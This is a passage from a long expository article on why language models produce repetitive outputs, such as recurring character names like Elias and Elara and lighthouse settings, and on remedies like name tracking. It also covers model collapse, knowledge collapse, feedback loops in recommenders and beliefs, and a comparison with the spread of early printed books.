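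In the task with 1 and 2, many runs with MARA produced both numbers almost equally often. The gains were smaller on ordinary chat prompts. A small Qwen model averaged 4.62 distinct kinds of answer with the better version of MARA, compared with 4.01 for the base model and 3.96 for a standard training method, with standard errors of about 0.25. But the answers with MARA did not differ more in meaning than those from the standard method. In a drug discovery task, MARA raised the number of different high-scoring molecules by about 4%, from 6,569 to 6,834.

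MARA also depends on the reward accurately identifying good answers. If a reward model mistakenly scores a strange answer above the minimum, the bonus for rarity makes that answer more common.

Springer and colleagues tried to preserve variety from the start of training. They added short annotations to pretraining documents, describing features such as the topic, the kind of text and the people in it. During supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to write an answer that fitted the annotations, but the training did not adjust how it chose them. In use, the model first wrote annotations and then an answer based on them.

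Models trained this way lost about a sixth as much diversity as models with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For stories, a 2.5-billion-parameter version closed about 85% of the diversity gap between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model. However, a developer has to annotate the pretraining text and train a new model on it, so the method cannot repair an existing one. Springer and colleagues focused on supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the diversity would survive later preference training.

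## Repeated outputs that were rare in the training text

The names and places in chatbots' stories are the hardest case to explain if training mostly amplifies what was already common. The words that models repeat most should then be common in their training text. In the 20,000 stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected from four models, 51.2% had a lighthouse and 26.5% had a character named Elias. The name was about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in published novels.

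### Tracing the words through the training data

The 11 words that Hamilton and Mimno found in 88.3% of the stories are three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven occupations (keeper, baker, mayor, clockmaker, fisherman, librarian and conductor) and "lighthouse". They picked these words because so many of the stories contained them, so the figure is somewhat higher than it would be for words chosen in advance. People rarely use these words in stories. Of the 272,600 human-written stories in the WritingPrompts collection, at most 1.4% contain any of the 11 words, and only 50 mention an Elias. The people were responding to many different prompts and the models to only five, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

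The models had different favorites. The table shows how often each word occurred per million words.

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | OLMo 7B Think | Human stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 1.3 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 2.8 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.03 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 3.0 |

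The 11 words are also uncommon in published novels and pretraining text, so Hamilton and Mimno searched the data from the later stages of OLMo 3's training, which its developer publishes. Only 3,053 (3.9%) of the 78,958 stories in that data contained any of the words. Many of the other stories had copyrighted characters or adult content.

The share rose from 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. The words were more common in the later training data than in human stories, but far less common than in the models' own stories.

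### How a small share can become the usual answer

One explanation is that late training data has an outsized influence. A request such as "tell me a story" looks much more like the prompts in that data than like anything in a novel, so those examples may affect the reply more than the novels do. The share among stories written for open-ended requests could also be much higher than 3.9%, because many requests in the data probably asked for particular characters or plots.

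Fortier and colleagues tested the effect of a single late example by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples, including one metaphor for each of five topics. When the added metaphor used the model's preferred comparison, that comparison appeared in 48–92% of its later answers, but the model's sixth most common comparison appeared in 1–12% when the metaphor used that one instead. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model needed five to seven copies to learn the comparison.

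So a few examples can have a large effect, mainly when the model already leans toward what they contain. Base models may already lean toward lighthouses. When Fortier and colleagues prompted the base version of Qwen3 to reply like an assistant, it compared hope to a lighthouse 34% of the time. This is only weak evidence that base models favor lighthouses as story settings, since the prompted model used them as a metaphor for hope.

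An answer can be rare overall and still be the most common single answer. Suppose 4% of stories are about a lighthouse and the other 96% are spread evenly over 9,600 themes, with 0.01% each. The lighthouse is then 400 times as common as any other theme. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would square each share and rescale the results to add up to 100%. The squares are 0.0016 for the lighthouse and 0.000096 for all the other themes combined, so the lighthouse would appear in 94% of stories.

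Preference training can sharpen probabilities in the same way. Real stories do not divide into themes this neatly, and the 3,053 stories in OLMo's data each shared at least one word with the list, but not necessarily a theme. The calculation shows only that amplification could turn a small share into a large majority if each alternative had a small enough share.

Another explanation is that training favors safe themes. As Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?* describes it, developers steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which may make harmless alternatives more prominent. (Gizmodo also says that Elias the lighthouse keeper appears in two thirds of the stories, which cannot be right if only 26.5% mention an Elias.)

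Avoiding risky content is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Even starting from the 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data, training could raise the share of lighthouse stories to 88.3% just by removing other stories only if it removed more than 98% of them. Many of those stories were unsuitable, but probably not that many. Something must also have favored lighthouses over other harmless subjects.

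The models may also have learned the words from one another. Hamilton gave this explanation in Cole's (2026) 404 Media article, *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*. Developers often create training data with other companies' models, so a habit can pass from one model to the next. Hamilton traces this habit to GPT-3.5, which generated the replies in many of the conversations in WildChat. Developers have used this dataset of a million chats to make further training sets. The name Elias appears in 166 of the chats, in stories with the same lighthouse style.

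Copying would explain how a rare name spread to models from unrelated companies, but not why GPT-3.5 first used the name, or why Gemini repeats Elias and GPT-5.4 Mini repeats Mara. Copying also makes the OLMo counts harder to interpret. If models wrote many of the stories in the later training data, the lighthouses in those stories are partly a result of models' tendency to write about lighthouses, as well as a possible cause of it.

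Hamilton and Mimno located the words but did not retrain a model without the 3,053 stories, so they have not shown that these stories cause the repetition. A deletion experiment like the one Kandpal and colleagues ran for trivia would show whether the lighthouses disappear from the outputs. Removing the data from one training stage at a time would show which stage contributes most to the repetition.

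### Old-fashioned themes in recent wording

The wording of these stories is not old, although their lighthouse keepers and clockmakers could suggest that models return to older material. If the models were drawing on old novels, they should use names that are common in those novels, but they use Elias, which is rare in published novels.

Some of the full names seem very recent. Cole reports that people hardly searched for "Elias Thorne" on Google before late 2025. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) cites a finding that "Elara Voss", a name OpenAI's models often use, had no presence before language models and now appears in at least 62 books on Amazon.

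Brzozowski and Chung also summarize attempts to find where such names came from. One writer pointed to a collection of science fiction book descriptions in which "Dr. Thorne" appears 204 times across 26 books. Another suggested that Elara Voss combines two video game characters, Elara Dorne and Lilian Voss. Both writers relied on resemblance, and neither tested the idea by changing a model's training data.

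### Banning names and keeping track of them

Banning a few familiar character names should stop the repetition if it is limited to those names. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested this and other remedies with 20 models, which wrote 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five given pictures or words in a fixed order.

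With an ordinary prompt, a model's most common name made up more than a fifth of the named characters in its stories on average. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most common names in the stories was among the five most common in official name records. The exception was French, where Leo ranked first in both but made up 16.6% of characters and only 0.7% of births.

The researchers measured repetition as the chance that two characters from a model's stories have the same name (the collision probability). They split this probability into the part from names that the model already used for at least 2% of its characters (familiar names) and the part from all other names (new names). The table gives averages for 19 models, leaving out one that rarely named its characters.

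| Method | From familiar names | From new names | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 7.0% | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| Ban on the model's 20 most frequent names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Reviewer that rejects overused names | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Tracking of names already used | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Giving the models a list of forbidden names cut repetition by more than three quarters, but most of the remaining repetition came from new names. Google's Gemma 3 used Hemlock 44 times. Llama 3.3 70B, the model left out of the averages, had used proper names in only 12% of its stories before it received the list. With the list, it named characters much more often and used Zorvath 78 times. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not reduce repetition at all.

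The ban also made names less realistic. In English stories, the share of names that appear in US records fell from 52% to 20%. This supports the view that the repetition does not depend on a name being common in the training text, since a model whose most-used names were banned could start repeating an even more unusual one.

The tracking method worked better because it responds to new favorites as they appear. It has several steps:

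1. The model writes a story with placeholders instead of names.
2. It suggests five sets of names and gives a probability for each set, as in verbalized sampling.
3. A program looks up how often each name has appeared in the model's ordinary stories and in the current series of stories, and takes the higher share as the name's score.
4. The program chooses the most probable set in which every name scores below 2%. If there is none, it takes the set with the lowest total score.
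5. It puts the names into the story and updates its counts.

A softer version chooses set i with a probability proportional to

pᵢ × e^(−λsᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave the set, sᵢ is the total score of its names, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. Suppose one set has a stated probability of 0.7 and a total score of 0.3, and another has a probability of 0.3 and a score of 0.02. The second set is chosen 30% of the time without a penalty and 88% of the time with λ at 10.

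Most of the improvement came without tracking. With λ at zero, which made the program ignore its counts, the collision probability fell from 7.3% to 0.8%, a drop of 89%. Placeholders alone were much less effective, since Elara remained the most common name in 8 of the 19 models. Asking for several sets with probabilities therefore seems to have mattered most. Still, favorite names persisted without tracking. One Qwen model kept using Elara for 9–12% of its characters throughout a series of 209 stories, but the name soon disappeared when tracking was on.

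The final figure of 0.4% somewhat overstates how well the method works. The researchers compared full names, so Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne counted as different, and about 40% of the names chosen with this method had more than one part, compared with 3–5% under ordinary prompts. When they compared only first names, the collision probability was 1.0%, barely below the 1.08% for the reviewer. The zero for familiar names is also largely a result of the rule, which rejects those names whenever possible.

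The method used 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary prompt. Three readers, one of them a researcher on the project, compared its stories with ordinary ones. They found its names more natural in six of the eight comparisons that produced a clear preference, but that result could be due to chance. Mozo Quesada and colleagues do not claim that the method makes plots more varied.

### Similar answers from different models

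Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that switching models may not help much if a user is tired of the outputs one model keeps repeating. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, chose 100 of them, and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. Their main results cover 25 of these models.

The study used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were. Unrelated texts score near 0 and identical ones score 1. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Between two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

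Some answers also shared exact wording. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a self-help page, though this is less surprising because they come from the same company.

For each request, Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers from the pool of 1,250 and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. It would be closer to one if each model had its own distinct answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues calculated in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that it would be about 22 if the models were impossible to tell apart. The observed average is therefore closer to the value expected from distinct models.

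The similarity scores are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues note that random pairs of answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but the answers in those pairs usually respond to different requests. Two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format, even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70–0.72, almost as high as the lower average scores between different models.

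They also found that 20–32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, depending on how they identified the ideas. In the original study, 61% of pairs from the same model scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is about two to three times the share that the request alone would explain. This comparison measures repetition within a model, so it is weaker evidence about similarity between models.

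The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Of the 2,150 answers that Schaeffer and colleagues obtained from Jiang and colleagues, 90.2% compared time to a river, as did 80.5% of a new set of 750 answers from 15 models. But time had some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics tested, and people have compared it to a river since ancient Greece. Neither study has a matched set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some but suspected that models had written most of them.

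The river and the lighthouse are different kinds of evidence. A model could have learned the river metaphor from many human texts, so the metaphor's popularity may come partly from its frequency in those texts, but frequency does not explain the popularity of Elias.

Models can also differ in which names they repeat. Brzozowski and Chung asked models to invent experts, with 30 prompts for each model. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez in 66%. OpenAI's models used Elara Voss most often, but in at most 23% of answers.

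These favorites also change between releases. Elena Vasquez appeared in only 6% of answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Brzozowski and Chung take this as evidence that Anthropic actively suppressed the name. But a change in the training data could have had the same effect, and the rate rose between some Claude models and fell between others.

### Shared data, shared methods and copying

Jiang and colleagues do not settle why different models give similar answers. Shared pretraining data is one likely reason, since developers take much of their text from the same web archives. Fortier and colleagues found that base models from three developers produced similar comparisons. When prompted to reply like an assistant, all three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Two of them most often compared time to a thief, and the third compared it to a river.

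Preference training cannot have caused the agreement, because these models had not had any. However, recent web text includes a lot of chatbot output, so even a base model may have learned some of its habits from other models. Frequency in the pretraining text does not predict these favorites on its own.

Shared training methods could strengthen the agreement between models. If raters at different companies share a typicality bias, models will become more alike where their base models had the same most likely output, but further apart where they had different ones. This could explain both why the river appears across models and why the names differ between model families.

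Similarity scores for the same three base models and their later versions would help to separate these causes, but even without them, a shared rare answer is more informative than a shared common one. Two models can easily learn to compare time to a river from different books, but they are much less likely to arrive independently at the name Elara, which appears in only 3 of the 272,600 human stories. Copying therefore seems a better explanation for the names than for the metaphors, although a rare source that several developers used could have the same effect.

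*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) provides direct evidence that these names are entering new training data. It describes safety-training prompts in about 30 languages, for which a model supplied the names. Among roughly 109,000 names, Elena appeared 2,954 times, Elara 669 times and Kaelen 625 times.

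## Feedback: when model outputs become training text

Model-written text can also enter training data through the public web, when people publish it, crawlers collect it, and developers train new models on the result. If the first model mentions rare things less often than people do, the next model has fewer examples of them to learn from. According to *ForTIFAI* (2025), this would happen even if a model matched its training text perfectly, as long as people generated text with greedy decoding or beam search.

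### How a rare answer disappears

Chance can remove rare material even when sampling follows the model's probabilities exactly. Suppose that 90% of human texts about red wine stains recommend salt, 9% soda water and 1% milk. A model learns these shares and writes 100 texts, of which 91 happen to recommend salt, 8 soda water and 1 milk. A second model learns only from those 100 texts and writes 100 more, of which 93 recommend salt, 7 soda water and none milk. A third model that learns only from the second set gives milk a probability of zero, so neither it nor any model trained only on its output will recommend milk.

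Suppose 1% of a model's answers are "milk", and each round of training uses 100 texts generated by the previous model. The first set of 100 texts will miss milk 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. The chance that milk has disappeared rises to 53% after two rounds and 62% after three. With 10,000 texts per round, losing milk would be almost impossible, but an answer with a 0.01% share would face the same risk that milk faced with 100 texts.

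If many series of models went through this process, milk would keep its 1% share on average, because it would become more common by luck in a few of them. Chance alone therefore narrows the answers without favoring the common one on average. The collision probability starts at 0.818 and averages 0.824 after three rounds, so it barely changes when a rare answer is lost. A low temperature does favor the common answer. At a temperature of 0.5, the first model would recommend milk only 0.012% of the time, and about 99% of its sets of 100 texts would not include it.

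### The first well-known experiment

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) popularized the term "model collapse" for this problem in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In early collapse, models lose information about the tail. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. They proved that, in a case like the wine stains, a series of models must eventually produce a single answer if each model learns only from the previous one's output and the sample size is fixed.

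The language experiment used OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters. Training it further on Wikipedia articles lowered its perplexity on such text from 115 to 34. The model then generated the next 64 tokens after each 64-token block of the training text, producing an artificial dataset of the same size. The next model was trained on that dataset, and so on, in five separate runs.

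Later models trained without any of the original text still learned part of the task but lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". (This could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or that it rose by 20 to 28 points.) The loss was minor when a random 10% of the original text was kept in each round. In one example, the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

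Later models produced more passages to which the original model assigned high probability, but also more that it would never have produced, so they were adding rare errors as well as losing rare material. Some of the damage may come from the use of beam search to generate the text, which favors probable text and often causes loops. When Shumailov and colleagues penalized repetition, perplexity doubled compared with the original, but the penalty also forced the models to choose less suitable words.

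The larger objection is that nobody trains models this way. *Simulating 'tail Collapse' in R* reproduces the loss of variety with a simple bell curve, but says its setup "in no way resembles how generative models actually are trained & used". Even in such a setup, collapse can be slow when each round has many samples, as Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found for simple distributions in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*.

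### Adding new text to the old

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared what happens when model-written text replaces the earlier training text and when it is added to it. They trained small GPT-2 and Llama 2 models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new dataset as large as the original. The next model was trained from scratch on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far, including the originals.

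Replacing the stories raised the loss on test stories with each round, for every model and at both temperatures tested. When the stories accumulated, the loss stayed the same or fell. The larger size of the accumulated datasets does not fully explain this difference, because performance still declined, though more slowly, when the researchers used equally large datasets of only model-written stories.

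Their mathematical analysis of a simpler kind of model helps explain the difference. If each dataset replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If data accumulate, round *i* adds an amount proportional to 1/*i*², and the sum

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If each dataset is as large as the accumulated one but contains only the latest model's output, round *i* adds an amount proportional to 1/*i*, and that sum grows without limit.

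Rare material can still disappear when the error is bounded. In an experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation preserved major differences such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses. The language experiment is weak evidence about rare material in human writing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained only on real data.

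Accumulation protects rare answers from chance losses much better than from a persistent bias. In the wine stain example, it would keep the original recommendation of milk in the training text forever. But if preference training stopped every model from recommending milk, that recommendation's share of the text would fall from 1% to 0.5% after one round, 0.33% after two and 0.25% after three.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for data selection. Developers often filter model-written text by comparing it with real examples. In the paper's mathematical model, adding outputs to the original data without a filter preserves most of the original variety, about 98% of the variance if each round adds 100 samples. If a filter keeps only the outputs closest to a fixed target, the variance eventually falls to zero, even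 though the original data remain in the collection.

The filter can therefore cause the collapse it is meant to prevent. For example, a hospital that checks artificial patient records against those of its own few patients might discard realistic records of conditions it has never treated. Qiao and colleagues found that a reference built from several institutions' data reduced the loss of variety. The proof assumes a single target and endless rounds, so it shows the direction of the effect but not how much variety a real developer would lose.

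### Which assumption fits real training

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. It estimates that in August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. That share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since. At the recent rate, it would pass half in late 2029.

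*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, gives a lower figure of 10% for English pages in July 2026. Much of the difference is probably because Pew counted the pages that one detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues used two detectors and corrected for their errors. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, Pew's figure was over a third.

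Accumulation is the more realistic assumption for pretraining, because new crawls still contain many old pages and developers reuse datasets from before chatbots. But developers also filter text, remove duplicates and give some sources more weight, so real training does not have all the protection of simple accumulation.

Some later training stages are closer to replacement. The example answers used to train one version of Olmo 3 came from two other models, and developers can create a new set for each release. Model habits can therefore spread at that stage even if most of the pretraining text is human. But the base model still retains what it learned from the pretraining text, so this is not the full replacement that Shumailov and colleagues tested.

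Detectors also measure wording, not where the ideas came from. Visokay and colleagues count a page that a model has edited, even if its human author supplied facts that appear nowhere else. Conversely, *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then writes the article without its help. No detector would flag the article, but it would still add the model's choices to the web.

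### Knowledge collapse

In that example, the person looks for and writes about a narrower range of things. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, uses the term knowledge collapse for a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth finding. Unlike model collapse, which is a fault in a model, knowledge collapse can happen while models stay the same, if people find a chatbot's summary good enough and stop visiting the archives that still hold the information.

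Peterson studied this with a simulation of 25 people. A bell-shaped curve represents knowledge, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, a person can pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for a sample from an AI system, or do neither. The AI samples come only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the center, which leaves out more than 40% of the curve. Public knowledge is an estimate of the curve based on the 100 most recent samples, and people earn more when their sample brings that estimate closer to the true curve.

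People can therefore notice that rare knowledge has become valuable and pay for it, which a model cannot do with its training data. In the main version, this did not stop cheaper AI samples from moving public knowledge further from the truth. Peterson measured the distance between the two on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, it was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were 50% cheaper.

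These results depend heavily on the settings. When the AI samples reached two standard deviations from the center, the effect was minimal. When people learned faster which kind of sample paid off, public knowledge narrowed less. The problem kept getting worse only if each new generation took existing public knowledge as all there was to know. Without generations, people lost some of the tail, but then the loss stopped.

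The simulation assumes that AI leaves out rare knowledge, so it can't be evidence that AI does. It also assumes that AI makes only common knowledge easier to find. A chatbot can also make obscure facts easier to find, as with the less-cited papers people opened after Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing.

A more recent economic model, *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describes a different route. When people work something out for themselves, they add a little to shared knowledge. If they take an AI agent's advice instead, they don't make that contribution. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) considers the risk real but notes that the result depends on how much less effort people would make, which the model does not measure. It also questions the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge of its own.

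### Recommenders that learn from their own effects

A recommender can narrow its own training data without writing any text, because what it recommends affects what people choose. Park, Lee and Lee (2026) simulated this in *EchoTrace*, using records of the films, books and local businesses people had chosen. They divided the later part of each record into five periods. In each period, the system recommended as many items to each person as that person had actually chosen. The simulation then treated every recommendation as a choice and retrained the system on these simulated choices.

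They tested three uses of a language model and compared the popularity of the recommended items with that of people's real choices. The recommended items were more popular than the real choices on all three datasets when the model wrote profiles of users and items. The same happened when it invented choices involving items that nobody had yet chosen, although that method is meant to help such items. When a model made the recommendations directly, their popularity stayed about the same or fell slightly, perhaps partly because the model invented between 4% and 13% of the items.

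Park and colleagues report that the popularity gap kept growing over the five periods. They describe the main experiment as a stress test, because real people ignore most recommendations and find things in other ways. The experiment shows that the loop can increase popularity bias when nothing interrupts it, but not how fast this happens on a real service.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Beliefs could go through a similar loop. People tell a chatbot what they think, developers train the next version on data that include those views, and the new version repeats them to other people. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop could lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change.

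In their mathematical model, many people and one AI system try to estimate the same number. Each person makes new measurements in every round, but also learns from the AI, which learns from everyone. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own, so they count the same evidence again and again. The group is certain to miss the truth if

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

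N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person, and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. With 100 people and equal trust on both sides, any trust level above 0.1 is enough for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues note that trust tends to fall as groups grow, and that fact-checking and other sources of knowledge work against lock-in.

They also had 100 copies of a small OpenAI model play people who repeatedly consulted an authority. The same model played the authority, which could see all their opinions. On each of four controversial topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. This may reflect that model's behavior more than that of people, who also talk to one another and learn from events.

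The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, the same collection of chats in which the name Elias appears. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas, mainly about morality, politics and religion, in what 167,062 users wrote over a year. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a new model version, although other measures gave mixed results for one of those dates.

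When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other differences, all six measures suggested that new versions reduced variety, but only two were statistically significant. Messages to a chatbot also reflect what people use it for, which can change without their beliefs changing. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The data do not show that users' ideas passed through training and came back to them, which is the central part of the hypothesis.

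### Whether the loop favors older material

Age makes no difference in the wine stain example. A remedy that people have shared for centuries and one that a chemist discovered last month are equally likely to disappear if each has a 1% share. New facts are often at risk because they are rare at first, but many old facts are rare too. The loop can also spread something new, as it seems to have done with Elara Voss.

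Training on model outputs can favor older answers when a model keeps writing about something that has changed. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) relates model collapse to Rogers' paradox, the puzzle that copying does not make a population better off even though it is easier than learning for oneself. If too many people copy, they keep using old answers after the world has changed. The paper cites a simulation in which people overcame this by learning for themselves when a copied answer failed.

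The size of the effect depends on how many new texts repeat an old answer. In the earlier example, 1,000 texts named the former chief executive and 100 texts from the latest year named the successor. If models had written 24 of those 100 and given the former name instead, the successor's share of all 1,100 texts would fall from 9% to 7%. This probably overstates the drop, since people often give a model current facts or let it search.

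Using older text to prevent model collapse could have a larger effect. Shumailov and colleagues argue that text from before the mass adoption of chatbots will become more valuable because it is almost entirely human. But text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contains nothing about later events. If a developer included the 1,000 older texts twice to protect the rare material in them, the successor's share would fall from 9% to 5%, even if people had written every new text.

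Developers could look for recent human text instead. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages in 2026. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 11.6% for the most central sites on the web and 27.5% for the least central. Central sites are those with the most links from other well-linked sites. Favoring them would keep the training text recent and mostly human, but it would leave out many small sites that cover less common subjects. The less central sites in the sample include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, and few university or government pages probably cover the same subjects.

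## Print: open access, crowded attention

Print has a clear advantage over language models in one kind of openness, which is that old and rare works survive as separate items. A library can keep a book on rabbit breeding that nobody has borrowed for decades, and the next person who wants it can still find it on the shelf. Openness can also mean that anyone can add a work, that readers can reach the works, or that readers spread their attention widely. Print's record on these is mixed, and readers concentrate on a small number of books much as a model can keep returning to a few answers.

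### Who can add a work

Before printing, the main obstacle to spreading a text was the labor of copying it. Eisenstein (1968), in *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought*, estimated that a hard-working copyist made two books in a little under a year, and that an early printed edition usually had 200 to 1,000 copies. One copyist would therefore have needed nearly 250 years to produce an edition of 500.

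Printing made each copy cheaper, but someone had to pay for a whole edition before selling any of it. Printers had to guess what would sell, and some guessed badly. Zainer's firm printed 36,000 books when Augsburg, its home city, had half that many people. Authorities also censored books. According to the University of Oregon's *Was there a media revolution in fifteenth-century Europe?*, Strasbourg's censorship began with a ban on a satire.

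Authors can now publish their own books, but getting a book into many shops is hard without a publisher or distributor. Price and censorship still matter. Books+Publishing's *Adult fiction stands out in 2025 US book trade roundup* (2026) mentions rising costs and book bans among the trade's problems.

Getting text into a model's training data can be easier than getting it published, because a crawler may collect any public web page and no publisher has to be persuaded. But developers then filter the pages, and the author usually can't find out whether a page got through, whereas an author rejected by a publisher knows it and can try another. Even if the page did get through, the model may learn almost nothing from a single page.

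### Whether works survive separately

The University of Oxford's *What was printed in the 15th century?* reports that 28,000 editions from that century survive in about 500,000 copies, an average of 18 per edition. The historians Febvre and Martin assume an average print run of no more than 500 (*Febvre and Martin on the Coming of the Book*). With runs of 500, there were once about 14 million copies of these editions, and fewer than 4% survive. But a library can scan a book, or a publisher can reprint it, from a single copy, however few people have read it.

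Some kinds of print survived much better than others. Early printers produced a substantial amount of material on current affairs for everyday use, and almost all of it has disappeared.

Every training text adjusts the same set of parameters rather than being stored as a separate item, so a developer cannot go through a trained model and list the books it has retained. Some passages still survive word for word. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave models ordinary writing tasks and searched 10 terabytes of web text for matches to the outputs. They measured the share of each output that fell within exact matches of at least 50 characters. The average ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini 1.5 models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus.

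People copied less than the models did. The researchers compared the outputs with stories, film reviews and explanations that people had posted online after the models' training cutoffs. The median human text of each kind contained no match. Human film reviews averaged over 7% overlap, mainly because of plagiarism. Of the 135 reviews that overlapped with the web text by at least 80%, 101 contained word-for-word copies of older reviews from the same site.

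Many of the matches in model outputs were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which recur because they are frequent. Memorization of particular texts also contributed. When the models wrote news articles about real events, the overlap was nearly twice as high for events before the models' training cutoff as for events after it. Long copies were rare. About 2.5% of outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000 characters.

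Models preserve some old text, but mostly in fragments that have lost their source. Aerni and colleagues found that models sometimes gave quotations the wrong author or none, whereas a reader who finds a quotation in a library book can see who published the book and when. Current rates may differ, because the models in this study date from 2024 and a prompt that discouraged copying lowered the average overlap for the Llama 3.1 models from about 16% to 6%.

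### Whether readers can reach them

A surviving book is of little use to someone who cannot afford it or read its language. About 77% of the books printed before 1500 were in Latin, and only a minority of Europeans could read. Eisenstein points out that printing let those who could read afford more books and keep them in one room, so a scholar no longer had to travel from library to library to compare them.

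Readers today have access to a very large number of titles. Publishers Weekly reports that Canadians bought nearly 48 million printed books in 2025, spread over 883,932 ISBNs (the numbers that identify editions), or about 54 copies per edition on average. Some works have several editions, so the number of different works was lower, but clearly still in the hundreds of thousands.

A model is easier to access than most libraries. It answers in seconds and can explain a Latin text to someone who knows no Latin. But while a library catalog lists an unpopular book as reliably as a popular one, a model may fail to recall a rare fact it has stored, as Calderon and colleagues found with facts from little-viewed Wikipedia pages.

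### What the first printers chose

Historians disagree about whether the printing press spread new ideas or old ones. Febvre and Martin calculate that 45% of the books printed before 1500 were religious. Classical, medieval and contemporary literature made up just over 30%, and law and science about 10% each. They conclude that printing did not, on the whole, speed up the acceptance of new ideas, and may even have slowed it by popularizing "long cherished beliefs" and giving them more authority.

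Their main example is the discovery of the Americas. In 1493, printers in Barcelona, Rome, Basel and Paris published Columbus's letter about his first voyage. But outside Spain and Portugal, the discoveries interested few people beyond a small circle of scholars, merchants and courtiers until about 1550.

The percentages are weak evidence that early printers favored old texts. They describe language and subject, and a religious book in Latin could have been written the year before it was printed. Cristina Dondi's exhibition on early printing, which the University of Oxford's page draws on, dated the works and found many more contemporary ones than historians had thought. Including the lost material on current affairs would raise the share of new writing further.

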